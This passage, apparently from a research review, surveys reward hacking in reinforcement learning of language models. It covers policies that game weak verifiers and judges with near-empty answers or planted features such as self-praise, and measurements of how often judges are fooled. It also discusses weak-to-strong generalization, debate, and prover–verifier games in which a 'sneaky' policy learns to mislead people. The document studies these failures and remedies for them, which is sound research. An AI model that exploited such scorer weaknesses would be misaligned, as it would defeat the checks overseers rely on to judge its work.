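The first scorer tested was a program that follows fixed rules. Almost every answer it accepted was correct, but such programs recognised only 86% of correct answers on average, because they could miss equivalent forms such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". They also rejected more correct answers when stronger models wrote them. A scorer can therefore fail to keep up with an improving policy by rejecting correct answers as well as by accepting wrong ones.

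Huang and colleagues tried to recover some of this lost credit by having a small language model review the answers that the program rejected. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, first in its original form and then after fine-tuning it to verify answers. On a fixed set of rejected answers, fine-tuning raised average precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

The fine-tuned model was the worse reward. The policy's best average score on six benchmarks was 55.0 when the program worked alone, 57.3 when the original model reviewed rejected answers, and 55.6 when the fine-tuned model did. After about 450 steps, the fine-tuned verifier's reward rose sharply while a reference score from GPT-4o fell steeply. The policy had started giving nearly empty or meaningless answers, which the verifier accepted. GPT-4o's verdicts agreed closely with those of human annotators on a sample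 of ordinary answers, and few people would accept these outputs as solutions.

The two verifiers began as the same model and had the same number of parameters, so size and general ability don't explain the difference. Gao and colleagues' account of overoptimisation fits better, because the policy had moved towards answers unlike those the verifier had learned to judge.

Huang and colleagues next tested a range of verifiers on 13 kinds of deliberately bad answer. The original model accepted 21.7% of one kind, and the fine-tuned version accepted 35.0%. The original was easy to fool too, even though the policy had not gamed it during training. They suggest that their policy wasn't strong enough to find the original's weaknesses, and that a stronger one might.

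In the same tests, accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of resistance to bad ones. General-Verifier had the best combination of precision (0.90) and recall (0.86), but it accepted 28.5% of bad answers of one kind. xVerify-3B had the same precision and a lower recall (0.78), yet it accepted no more than 1.1% of bad answers of any of the six main kinds. Even the xVerify model with 0.5 billion parameters accepted few bad answers, while Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a specialised mathematics model, accepted 12.0% on average.

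Huang and colleagues then trained the policy with xVerify-3B. The verifier's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's reference score throughout training, although the policy had more than twice as many parameters. A smaller scorer can therefore stay accurate during training, at least when it only has to compare an answer with a key and a program handles the easy cases.

The xVerify models return a verdict without writing any reasoning. Huang and colleagues think this makes them more robust, because there is no intermediate reasoning for a bad answer to distort. Liu and colleagues, however, found that the judges that scored immediately were the easiest to game. The difference may come from the tasks, since comparing two mathematical answers takes little reasoning and judging an open-ended response takes a lot. The xVerify models also had different training data from the others, so their robustness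 may not come from the missing reasoning.

### Which weaknesses does a policy find?

A scorer can have many weaknesses, and a policy will find only some of them. To see which, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known ones. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to a judge's normal score whenever a response has a chosen feature:

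reward = normal score + 0.5 × bonus,

where the bonus is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular layout. Because the researchers recorded the two parts separately, they could tell when the policy began to pursue the bonus instead of better responses.

The policy was Qwen3-4B and the judge was Qwen3.5-27B. The eight runs covered four features on each of two tasks, instruction following and health questions. The policy gamed the reward in six of them, starting between step 68 and step 478.

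Wang, Hao and colleagues compared these starting points with how often each feature had appeared in good and bad responses during the first 60 steps. They used an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature was more common in good responses and below 1 if more common in bad ones. Self-praise had the lowest ratios, 0.53 and 0.57, and the policy took more than 450 steps to start exploiting it on either task. The favoured words had ratios of 0.91 and 1.09, and exploitation began by step 116. Blessings on health questions had a ratio of 1.02, and exploitation began after 68 steps.

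Their explanation is that training for quality also strengthens whatever often accompanies quality. If good responses contain a favoured word, the policy will use that word more often before the bonus has had much influence. Six cases can't establish a general rule, but if the explanation holds, the first bias a policy learns to exploit may be one towards something that usually accompanies good writing, and such a bias does little harm to a scorer's accuracy on fixed data.

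How easily a policy can produce a feature also matters. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for the required layout, it succeeded in 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for each of the other features. The layout also spread much more slowly through the policy's responses after gaming began.

Wang, Hao and colleagues think the favoured feature was too rare in the two runs without gaming for the policy to discover it in the time available. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) includes a direct test of this idea, using a judge built to accept any answer with a particular formatting flaw. In one run, the policy began to exploit the judge at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples. Another policy, which the researchers had not first prepared to make this mistake, produced only 5 flawed answers in 76,800 attempts and never exploited the judge. Rarity could also explain why Huang and colleagues'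 policy did not game the original version of their small verifier.

The CHERRL judge had nearly seven times as many parameters as the policy, but the policy still exploited it. On HealthBench, the policy trained with a bonus for self-praise ended at 36.1, below its starting score of 42.8, while a policy trained on the judge's normal score reached 47.4. Because the researchers added the bonus themselves, these results show what a policy can do with a bias in a large judge but don't measure how often large judges have such biases.

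### What the experiments varied

These studies each changed something about the scorer or the policy, but most didn't measure which of the two was more capable.

| Study | Policy | Scorer | What changed between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues | 7B; also 14B and 32B | GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B | The verifier, then the policy's size under the weaker one |
| Liu and colleagues | 4B to 8B | 1.7B to 14B | The judge's size, its training and whether it reasoned |
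| Wen and colleagues | 7B | Reward models, or two simple tests for code | The reward and the task |
| Huang and colleagues | 7B | A program, alone or with a small verifier | The kind of verifier and its training |
| Wang, Hao and colleagues | 4B | 27B | The bias planted in the judge |

Using a less accurate scorer with the same policy also reduces the scorer's lead over the policy, so either change could explain an increase in gaming. To separate them, an experiment needs scorer-policy pairs in which the scorer's lead is similar but its accuracy differs, or the reverse.

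Haosen Wang (2026) tested this in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* by training policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The judges scored each solution without seeing the correct answer. Wang measured each judge's accuracy before training by its AUC, the chance that it scores a correct solution higher than a wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

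The measure of gaming was the fooled fraction:

fooled fraction = (share of wrong answers accepted now − share accepted at the start) / (1 − share accepted at the start).

If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers at the start and 60% later, the fooled fraction is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. A judge that comes to accept every wrong answer has a fooled fraction of 1. These are some of the values after 100 to 150 steps:

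| Judge | AUC on the 0.5B policy's solutions | Fooled fraction, 0.5B policy | Fooled fraction, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 0.67 | Not tested |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 0.85 | Not tested |

Within the Qwen2.5 family, the larger and more accurate judges were gamed less. Across families, accuracy predicted gaming less well. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B had almost the same AUC, but the policy fooled the Qwen judge more. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had AUCs between 0.83 and 0.89, but their fooled fractions ranged from 0.37 to 0.85. A different predictor had worked better than AUC on the first eight combinations of policy and judge, but Wang's blind test of it on three new judges was inconclusive.

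The most informative comparison is between the smaller policy paired with the 3-billion-parameter judge and the larger policy paired with the 7-billion-parameter judge. Wang calculated each judge's lead over its policy from the judge's AUC and the policy's accuracy on the problems. Although the 3-billion-parameter judge had the larger lead, its fooled fraction reached 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner and later settled at twice the level of the larger judge's. This suggests that the judge's own accuracy mattered more than its lead over the policy.

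Across all 12 combinations, the fooled fraction correlated at −0.69 with AUC and −0.30 with the lead. But the 95% interval for the difference between these correlations ran from −0.95 to 0.00, so Wang concludes that the data can't formally separate the two explanations.

Wang's policies benefited little or not at all before the gaming began, unlike those that Mahmoud and colleagues trained. Accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any combination, and with a judge of 1 billion parameters, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. When Wang rewarded the larger policy for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points.

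Only one combination used a judge smaller than the policy: Qwen3-0.6B judging the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Its fooled fraction reached 0.98, compared with 0.97 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. This does not show that a smaller judge does more harm, but a fraction of 0.97 left almost no room for a worse result. The smaller judge was also nearly as good at the task as the policy, solving 58.5% of the test problems compared with the policy's 61%.

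Few other studies have varied the gap. Gao and colleagues and Raychev and colleagues varied the policy's size, but neither measured the policy and the scorer on the same task. Experiments of this kind have rarely tested a policy that is clearly more capable than its scorer, which is the case that matters most for oversight.

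## When can a weaker scorer still improve a stronger policy?

A scorer can mark a task well without being good at doing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but anyone with a calculator can check that 83 × 97 works. Similarly, a model that would never have mentioned a frisbee when captioning an image may still be able to confirm that the frisbee is red. Other tasks don't have this advantage, such as finding a subtle mistake in a long argument, which may take as much skill as writing the argument.

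Even where a weak scorer makes many mistakes, it can still improve a policy. This depends largely on whether the mistakes follow a pattern.

### Random and systematic mistakes

Suppose a policy answers questions in two styles. Its careful answers are right 80% of the time and its confident ones 50% of the time. At the start, 80% of its answers are careful, so 74% of all its answers are right.

Suppose one verifier misjudges 30% of answers at random. Another judges every careful answer correctly but accepts every confident one. If a fifth of the answers are confident and half of those are wrong, the second verifier misjudges 10% of answers.

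| | Careful answers | Confident answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share that are right | 80% | 50% |
| Average reward from the verifier with random mistakes (70% accurate) | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Average reward from the verifier with systematic mistakes (90% accurate) | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Training against a 70% accurate verifier that favours careful answers can raise the policy's accuracy to 80%, while training against a 90% accurate verifier that favours confident answers can lower it to 50%.

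If a verifier accepts right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, whatever their style, then

average reward = f + (t − f) × share of answers that are right.

With random mistakes, t is 0.7 and f is 0.3. Every difference in quality keeps its direction but shrinks to 40% of its true size, which slows learning. Over 100 answers in each style, the difference of 0.12 in reward is about 1.7 times its standard error, so luck could easily hide it. Over 1,000 answers it is about 5.4 times, but more answers don't help with the systematic mistakes.

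### Accurate scorers that teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) proves that even a reward model that ranks every output correctly can train a policy extremely slowly if it gives the policy's outputs nearly equal scores. A less accurate reward model with more widely spread scores can then produce a better policy in the same time.

Suppose four responses are ordered from worst to best. One scorer gives them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, ranking them perfectly. Another gives them 0, 0.6, 0.4 and 1, with the middle two in the wrong order. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, an update depends on how far each reward is from the average, so the accurate scorer's updates would be about 32 times smaller.

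GRPO would remove most of this handicap, because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores in each group. The best response would get an advantage of 1.34 from the accurate scorer and 1.39 from the other. But the division also magnifies noise, as with the equally good captions, and a group of responses with equal scores still provides no training signal.

Razin and colleagues also showed that the same reward model can give widely varying scores to one policy's outputs and nearly identical scores to another's. A strong policy's outputs may differ in ways that a weak scorer can't detect, so the policy might stop improving even without gaming the reward.

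### What a strong model can learn from weak labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a strong model can learn to do better than the weak model that supervises it. They were concerned that people will one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves, so they used a small model in place of the people.

They first fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. To find the student's ceiling, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels. Their main measure is

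performance gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score).

In one experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier that labelled 56.6% of test images correctly. The student, a simple classifier that used the features of a more modern vision model, reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. With AlexNet's labels, it recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points between AlexNet's accuracy and its own accuracy with correct labels, or 42%.

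The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about 10 million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size |
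| Predicting which ChatGPT response people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would recover none of the gap. Burns and colleagues think students recovered some of it because they already had much of the ability they needed, and the labels mainly showed them which task to do. Larger students also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones. In a separate test with artificial errors, students generally did better when the errors were hard to imitate. This fits the example of the two verifiers, since a student can copy random errors only by memorising them.

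Adding a loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels, also helped. On the language benchmarks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

The poor result on ChatGPT preferences is discouraging because predicting preferences is what a reward model does. Burns and colleagues don't know why this task was harder, but some of their other results suggest possible reasons. Training the models on the conversations without the preference labels raised the share of the gap recovered by about 10 to 20 percentage points, so the original models may not have very clearly represented the qualities people prefer. Students with much weaker supervisors also improved at first but got worse before finishing one pass through the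 data. When the researchers combined the extra training with stopping at the best point, students recovered 30 to 40% of the gap, but finding that point requires correct labels.

This is only indirect evidence about rewards, because the students learned from a fixed set of labels and couldn't try different outputs to see what the supervisor would accept. A reward model trained this way might do well on a test and still be easy to game, and Burns and colleagues list this as a question for future work. They also think their set-up may make the problem look easier than it will be, because a future model will probably be very good at imitating human judgments, including the mistakes.

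Later theoretical work supports stopping early. According to *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the weak supervisor and the training objective are the main limits on a student in classification tasks. The supervisor should be accurate on new examples and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. The student should stop training before it fits the supervisor's mistakes.

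### Reinforcement learning with a bad answer key

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning (GRPO) to train Qwen and Llama policies of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, science and graph problems. They weakened the supervision by giving the policy very few problems, putting wrong answers in the answer key, or replacing the key with a reward based on the policy's own answers. They did not use a weaker model as the scorer.

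What best separated success from failure was how long the training reward kept rising before it levelled off. They defined this point as the first step at which the reward reached 99% of its maximum. The following results come from training on only eight mathematics problems:

| Policy | Step at which the reward levelled off | Gain on MATH-500 by then | Gain on AMC | Gain on SCP-Hard (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
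| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 18.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 12.7 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 3.9 |

The Llama policy soon earned nearly full reward on its eight problems but learned little that helped with other problems. The researchers conclude that it memorised the answers. Levelling off early did not always mean learning less, because Qwen2.5-1.5B levelled off sooner than the mathematics model and still gained slightly more on MATH-500.

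Rahman and colleagues looked for a property of the policies that could explain the difference. Llama's responses were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of exploration wasn't the problem. But on mathematics, more of Llama's correct answers came with reasoning that didn't support them. The researchers call this low reasoning faithfulness, and used a language model to judge it. On science problems, faithfulness was high for every policy and predicted little by itself. The policies that generalised best on these problems had the widest variety of faithful responses.

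Most surprisingly, Qwen policies still improved on mathematics and science when the answer key was wrong for 70% of the problems. Llama policies on the same subjects, and Qwen policies on graph problems, did worse once half the key was wrong.

Each wrong answer in the key was the policy's most common mistake on that problem, so training rewarded mistakes that the policy was already inclined to make. However, the wrong answers to different problems probably had little in common, so the policy could get credit for them only by learning them one at a time, while sound reasoning helped on every problem with a correct key. A weaker model's mistakes would be more dangerous if they shared a pattern, such as accepting any answer with a confident explanation.

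Rewards based on the policy's own answers mostly failed. Rewarding answers that matched the policy's most common answer to a problem helped only the Qwen models specialised in mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science for a while, but after 500 steps it collapsed to a single output. A reward based on the policy's confidence led to collapse in every setting. Unlike a faulty answer key, which the policy can't change, agreement among its own answers is easy for it to increase.

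Rahman and colleagues then tested whether better preparation would help the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, whose instruction-trained version had failed to improve. Fine-tuning it on worked reasoning, but not on solutions without the reasoning, helped when there were few problems to train on or when the policy's majority answer set the reward. With the faulty key, the model also needed further pretraining on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text to improve. Combining the two gave the best results under all three kinds of weak supervision.

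This is good evidence that the starting policy matters as much as the reward. It doesn't show that faithfulness is the cause, because worked reasoning also teaches a model new ways to solve problems.

### A weak reference caption

In *VCap*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied weak supervision to captions. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct with a reward that uses a reference caption but doesn't require the policy to imitate it. The model itself had written the references before training.

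The scorer receives the image, the reference and the policy's caption. It looks for facts that the reference mentions and the policy's caption leaves out, and for statements on which the two captions disagree. It then checks each of these against the image, so that a mistake in the reference doesn't count against the policy. Finally, it gives marks from 0 to 10, which a program combines:

reward = 0.05 × correctness + 0.04 × completeness + 0.01 × text quality.

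The reference is the weak part of this design, but the scorer may not be weak. Lu and colleagues describe the scorer only as a frozen multimodal model, without giving its name or size. It could be much larger than the 8-billion-parameter policy, so their results don't show that a weaker scorer would work in this design.

Their mathematical argument concerns the reference. Suppose an image contains N facts, of which the reference gives m, chosen at random. If the policy's caption gives c correct facts, the chance that it includes everything in the reference is

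(c/N) × ((c − 1)/(N − 1)) × … × ((c − m + 1)/(N − m + 1)).

If the caption also contains e false statements, the chance that none of them conflicts with a fact in the reference is

((N − m)/N) × ((N − m − 1)/(N − 1)) × … × ((N − m − e + 1)/(N − e + 1)).

For an image with ten facts, these formulas give:

| Policy's caption | Reference with 2 facts | Reference with 5 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that 6 correct facts cover the reference | 0.33 | 0.02 |
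| Chance that 8 correct facts cover the reference | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Chance that 10 correct facts cover the reference | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that one false statement escapes notice | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With either reference, the best caption is complete and contains no false statements. A longer reference increases the penalty for mistakes and omissions but doesn't change which caption is best. If the reward instead measured similarity to the reference, the best caption would be a copy of the reference.

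The argument assumes that references are random samples of the facts, but they aren't. Captioners usually mention the main subject and often leave out details like a vent on a distant wall. If the references only ever cover six of the ten facts, the formulas give full marks to a caption with those six, and false statements about the other four are never caught. Lu and colleagues make the same criticism of question-based rewards like CapRL's.

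The policy and its references also came from the same model, so they probably share some mistakes. If both captions mention a dog that isn't in the image, nothing may prompt the scorer to check for it. But the scorer's instructions include comparing the caption with the image more generally, so the real reward may catch errors that the formulas miss.

The other assumption is that the scorer settles disagreements correctly. Occasional random misreadings would only weaken the reward, but consistent errors, such as always misreading small print, would teach the policy to make the same mistakes. Settling disagreements correctly can be hard. In one of the paper's examples, three pedestrians walk from left to right in the reference caption and from right to left in the trained policy's caption. After a second round of training, with references from the first trained policy, the caption mentions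 three pedestrians and then seems to add a fourth. Lu and colleagues nevertheless describe this sequence of captions as free of new inventions.

On CapMAS, a benchmark for detailed captions, the average score rose from 77.9 to 81.5 after the first round and 83.5 after the second, compared with 81.4 for GPT-5.4. The factuality component rose from 76.3 to 86.4. Video captions improved less evenly. On VCapsBench, coverage rose from 71.7 to 83.6, but the inconsistency score worsened from 11.8 to 13.7.

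The researchers also trained policies without parts of the reward. When the scorer had the image but no reference, the CapMAS average was 77.7, about the same as before training. When it had the reference but no image, the average was 81.0. Checking disagreements against the image as well added only half a point, although it added 1.7 points on another benchmark, DecapBench. Most of the CapMAS gain therefore seems to come from the reference, even though the untrained policy wrote it. A specific list of things to check may help a scorer more than a general request for a judgment.

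Lu and colleagues also compared the reward with human rankings of captions from five models on 500 images. For each of the ten pairs of models, they calculated the share of images on which the reward and the human ranking agreed on the better caption. Agreement averaged 61.1% and ranged from 49.3% to 71.7% across the pairs. They compare this with 50% for random guessing, but they counted ties as agreement, which would also raise the figure for random guessing above 50%.

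The human annotators confirmed fewer omissions in the trained policy's captions than in any other model's, and fewer false statements than in all but one other model's. But its captions averaged 1,511 words, compared with 351 to 497 for the others. The annotators judged accuracy, completeness and detail, not whether they would want to read the captions. As with CapRL-3B, a caption can contain more correct facts and still be worse for most readers.

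### Making the evaluator's job easier

Another approach is to help the weak evaluator. In a debate, two models defend different answers and a judge chooses between them. The judge may not be able to find the flaw in an argument, but the opposing model is more likely to be chosen if it points the flaw out.

Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about stories that the judge could not read. Debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and people 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without the debate or the story. Selecting the debaters' most persuasive arguments made judges even more accurate. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a single policy with no opponent to challenge it learned to persuade people of wrong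 answers.

The main objection is that these judges lacked information rather than ability, and the genuine quotations gave them some of that information. In Kenton and colleagues' comparisons, when the judge couldn't read the source article, debate worked better than having it answer alone. The results were mixed when the judge's only disadvantage was being less capable. Neither study used the judge's verdicts to train a policy with reinforcement learning.

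*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, both from 2026, reach conflicting conclusions about whether debate improves a weaker model's judgments.

Kirchner and colleagues used prover–verifier games, which help the evaluator by changing what the policy writes. They trained a small verifier to predict whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct, then trained the larger policy to play two roles. Both roles earned reward for convincing the verifier, the helpful role with correct solutions and the sneaky role with wrong ones. They then trained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

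Over several rounds, the helpful policy solved more problems and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also became more accurate at checking the helpful solutions, although they took no part in the training. They became less accurate at checking the sneaky ones, so the training also produced a policy that was better at misleading people.

The small verifier learned from solutions to problems with known answers, so the researchers could correct its mistakes after each round. This might not be possible with a very capable policy, because researchers can't retrain the verifier this way if nobody knows which of the policy's solutions are right.

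## Which changes to the reward and the training reduce gaming?

A more accurate verifier reduced gaming in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, but a developer may not have a better scorer, or may find one too expensive to run on every output. Developers can also train less against the scorer they have, combine it with other scorers, update it as the policy changes, or change what it rewards. Except for the test of CapRL++'s length penalty, the tests of these remedies used judges, verifiers and reward models, so they are indirect evidence about question-answering models.

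### Training less against the scorer

A KL penalty slows real improvement as well as the drift towards outputs that the scorer overrates. When Gao and colleagues added one to reinforcement learning, the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy did not measurably improve. Training settled at a shorter distance, much as it would if stopped early. They warned that this result might depend on their settings.

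A small KL penalty may do almost nothing to reduce gaming. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems against a fixed verifier of the same nominal size, with a KL weight of 0.001. The policy's average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 54.9% to 38.9%. This is a weak test of KL penalties in general, because the weight was small and the published algorithm resets the comparison model to the current policy at every iteration, which limits the size of each step but not the total distance the policy moves. Still, the result shows that including a KL penalty doesn't by itself protect a policy.

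Early stopping is simpler. The developer tracks a reference score during training and keeps the version of the policy that scored highest. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report data that can be used to judge how well this would work. They trained Qwen3 policies of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and every 20 steps Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave each policy a reference score on separate test prompts.

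With ordinary training, the 8B policy's medical reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave the same responses climbed to 72%. On science, the reference score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and had fallen to about 46% by step 600. A developer who kept the checkpoint with the highest reference score would have avoided the decline. These peaks slightly overstate performance, because each is the highest of about 30 measurements on the same prompts.

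The added expense comes from computing the reference score. In the science run, GPT-4o-mini scored roughly 610,000 responses, from about 1.3 passes through 29,418 prompts with 16 responses each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 21,000, but at 20 to 25 times the price per token. The test rubrics were much shorter than the training rubrics, which lowers the cost. A developer could also check less often, but would risk missing the peak.

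Early stopping also depends on the reference judge. If the policy learns to exploit that judge too, as Liu and colleagues' Llama policy did, the reference score has no peak to show when to stop. Even a correctly chosen version keeps any gaming that began before the peak. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weaker verifier, about 39% of newly credited points were undeserved early in training, while the policy was still improving overall.

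Hosking and Riedel suggested using the score only to filter or rank finished outputs, without training on it. A wrongly credited output can then be selected only if the policy happens to write it. The invented policy's outputs are 30% good, and 0.1% are bad ones that the scorer rates above everything else. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 outputs gives a wrongly credited one 1.6% of the time and a good one about 98% of the time. Training the same policy with a weak KL penalty made 98.7% of its outputs wrongly credited.

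Ranking becomes less safe as the number of outputs grows. With 1,000 outputs to choose from, the scorer would pick a wrongly credited one 63% of the time. The developer also has to generate the extra outputs for every request, and the policy never improves. Fine-tuning the policy once on its top-ranked outputs would avoid the need to generate extra outputs each time, but repeating this many times would probably bring back the problems of ordinary training.

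### Using several scorers

If one scorer overrates an output, another may not. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained several reward models and combined their scores cautiously, using either the lowest score or the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. They followed Gao and colleagues' set-up and included runs in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious scores always reduced overoptimisation, and with a small KL penalty they prevented it without lowering performance.

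Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles of reward models did better than single models, especially when the members came from separate pretraining runs and not just separate fine-tuning runs. But policies still gamed the ensembles in some ways, because all the members made similar mistakes.

Suppose three scorers each wrongly accept 10% of bad outputs, and an output earns a reward only if all three accept it. If their mistakes are independent, 0.1% of bad outputs earn a reward. If they all make the same mistakes, the figure is still 10%, and the two extra scorers add expense but no protection. Large models can share mistakes too, as GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 did with Liu and colleagues' Llama policy.

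An ensemble of answerers would probably have the same weakness, though this is an inference. If asked the colour of a banana, two answerers will both say "yellow", even without the caption. Requiring them to agree would help more against random guessing, since two independent guesses among four options would both be right only one time in 16. But it would also lower the reward of a good caption whenever one answerer misread it.

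Yang, Guo and colleagues point out that ensembles require developers to train and run extra reward models. Their method, rubric dropout, gets some of the variety of an ensemble from a single judge by changing which criteria count at each step.

### Updating the scorer as the policy changes

Hong and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a basic problem with fixed reward models, not a result of poor training settings. A fixed scorer keeps the same weaknesses while the policy trains against it. Their method, Cooper, trains the scorer alongside the policy.

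Cooper's scorer is VerifyRM, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that receives the problem, the known answer and the policy's solution, and gives a score between 0 and 1. In each training step, the policy writes 16 solutions, VerifyRM scores them, and GRPO updates the policy. VerifyRM is then trained on a pair of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one wrong.

The correct solution is one of the policy's own. Math-Verify, a program that compares final answers with the key, selects it. This program recognised only 63% of correct answers in a test, but 96% of those it accepted really were correct, so it is reliable enough to choose examples. To get the wrong solution, a language model rewrites the correct one so that it reaches a different answer, and Math-Verify confirms that the new answer is wrong. VerifyRM's parameters then change to reduce

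loss = −log σ(score of the correct solution − score of the wrong one),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and the scores are those before VerifyRM converts them to the range 0 to 1. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the correct solution leads by 3, it is 0.05.

Hong and colleagues compared this with a program-only reward and with VerifyRM left unchanged. The figures are average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

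| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| VerifyRM, fixed | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| VerifyRM, updated during training | 58.0% | 42.7% |

With the fixed scorer, the Qwen policy's training reward jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120, just as its accuracy on MATH-500 began to collapse. With the updated scorer, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising. Both runs began with the same scorer and policy, so this is strong evidence that updating the scorer prevented gaming.

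The practical gain is much smaller. Cooper beat Math-Verify alone by only about half a point, which could easily be luck. Cooper needs Math-Verify and a known answer for every problem, so a developer who can use Cooper could also use Math-Verify alone, which takes less compute. Cooper would be more valuable on tasks where a program can confirm some correct answers but misses most of them.

Updating VerifyRM during Cooper's training made it much harder to game but hardly changed its accuracy on VerifyBench, a fixed test of answer checking. It scored 89.4% before the policy trained against it and stayed around 89.7% during training. xVerify-3B scored only 82.2% on the same test, yet Huang, Zeng and colleagues' policy did not game it, though the two experiments used different policies and problems.

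A developer couldn't apply Cooper directly to an answerer, because a program can confirm that the answerer's reply matches the key but not that the caption supports the reply. One possible adaptation is to take a caption that mentions a red frisbee, have another model delete the colour, and train the answerer to reply that the caption doesn't give the colour. This would target guessing, which is one source of false credit, but the idea is inferred from Cooper's design and hasn't been tested.

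### Giving the scorer access to the policy's internal states

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes R2M, a method that updates the scorer without an answer key. A language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token it processes. R2M passes the policy's final hidden states to the reward model, which combines them with its own representation of the response before giving a score. Early in training the reward model relies on its own representation, and the weight on the policy's states gradually increases.

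After each policy update, the reward model also trains on the policy's latest outputs. For each prompt, it learns to prefer the response it scored highest more strongly over the one it scored lowest. An extra term spreads out the scores within a group, because the policy learns little from nearly equal scores. To save computation, this training updates only the reward model's scoring layer and the part that reads the hidden states.

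Huang, Xia and colleagues trained two policies on general conversation with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They tested them on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares responses. The win rates below are adjusted for length:

| Reward model, with GRPO | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | LLaMA3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 15.5% | 22.9% |
| Fixed | 22.7% | 29.5% |
| Only the scoring layer updated | 23.5% | 32.0% |
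| R2M | 25.8% | 35.6% |

R2M's gains seem to depend on the hidden states. In runs with RLOO, a training method similar to GRPO, the LLaMA policy's win rate was 34.5% with R2M and 28.4% with the fixed reward model. When the researchers replaced the hidden states with random noise, the win rate fell to 25.4%. Adding hidden states to a reward model that had not been trained to use them also made the results worse. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, R2M raised the RLOO win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%.

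These results show that R2M produces better policies, but not that it prevents gaming. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%, which may explain the improvement. R2M's policies also moved further from their starting points than policies trained with the fixed reward model, and still performed better. A strict KL penalty might have prevented some of that improvement.

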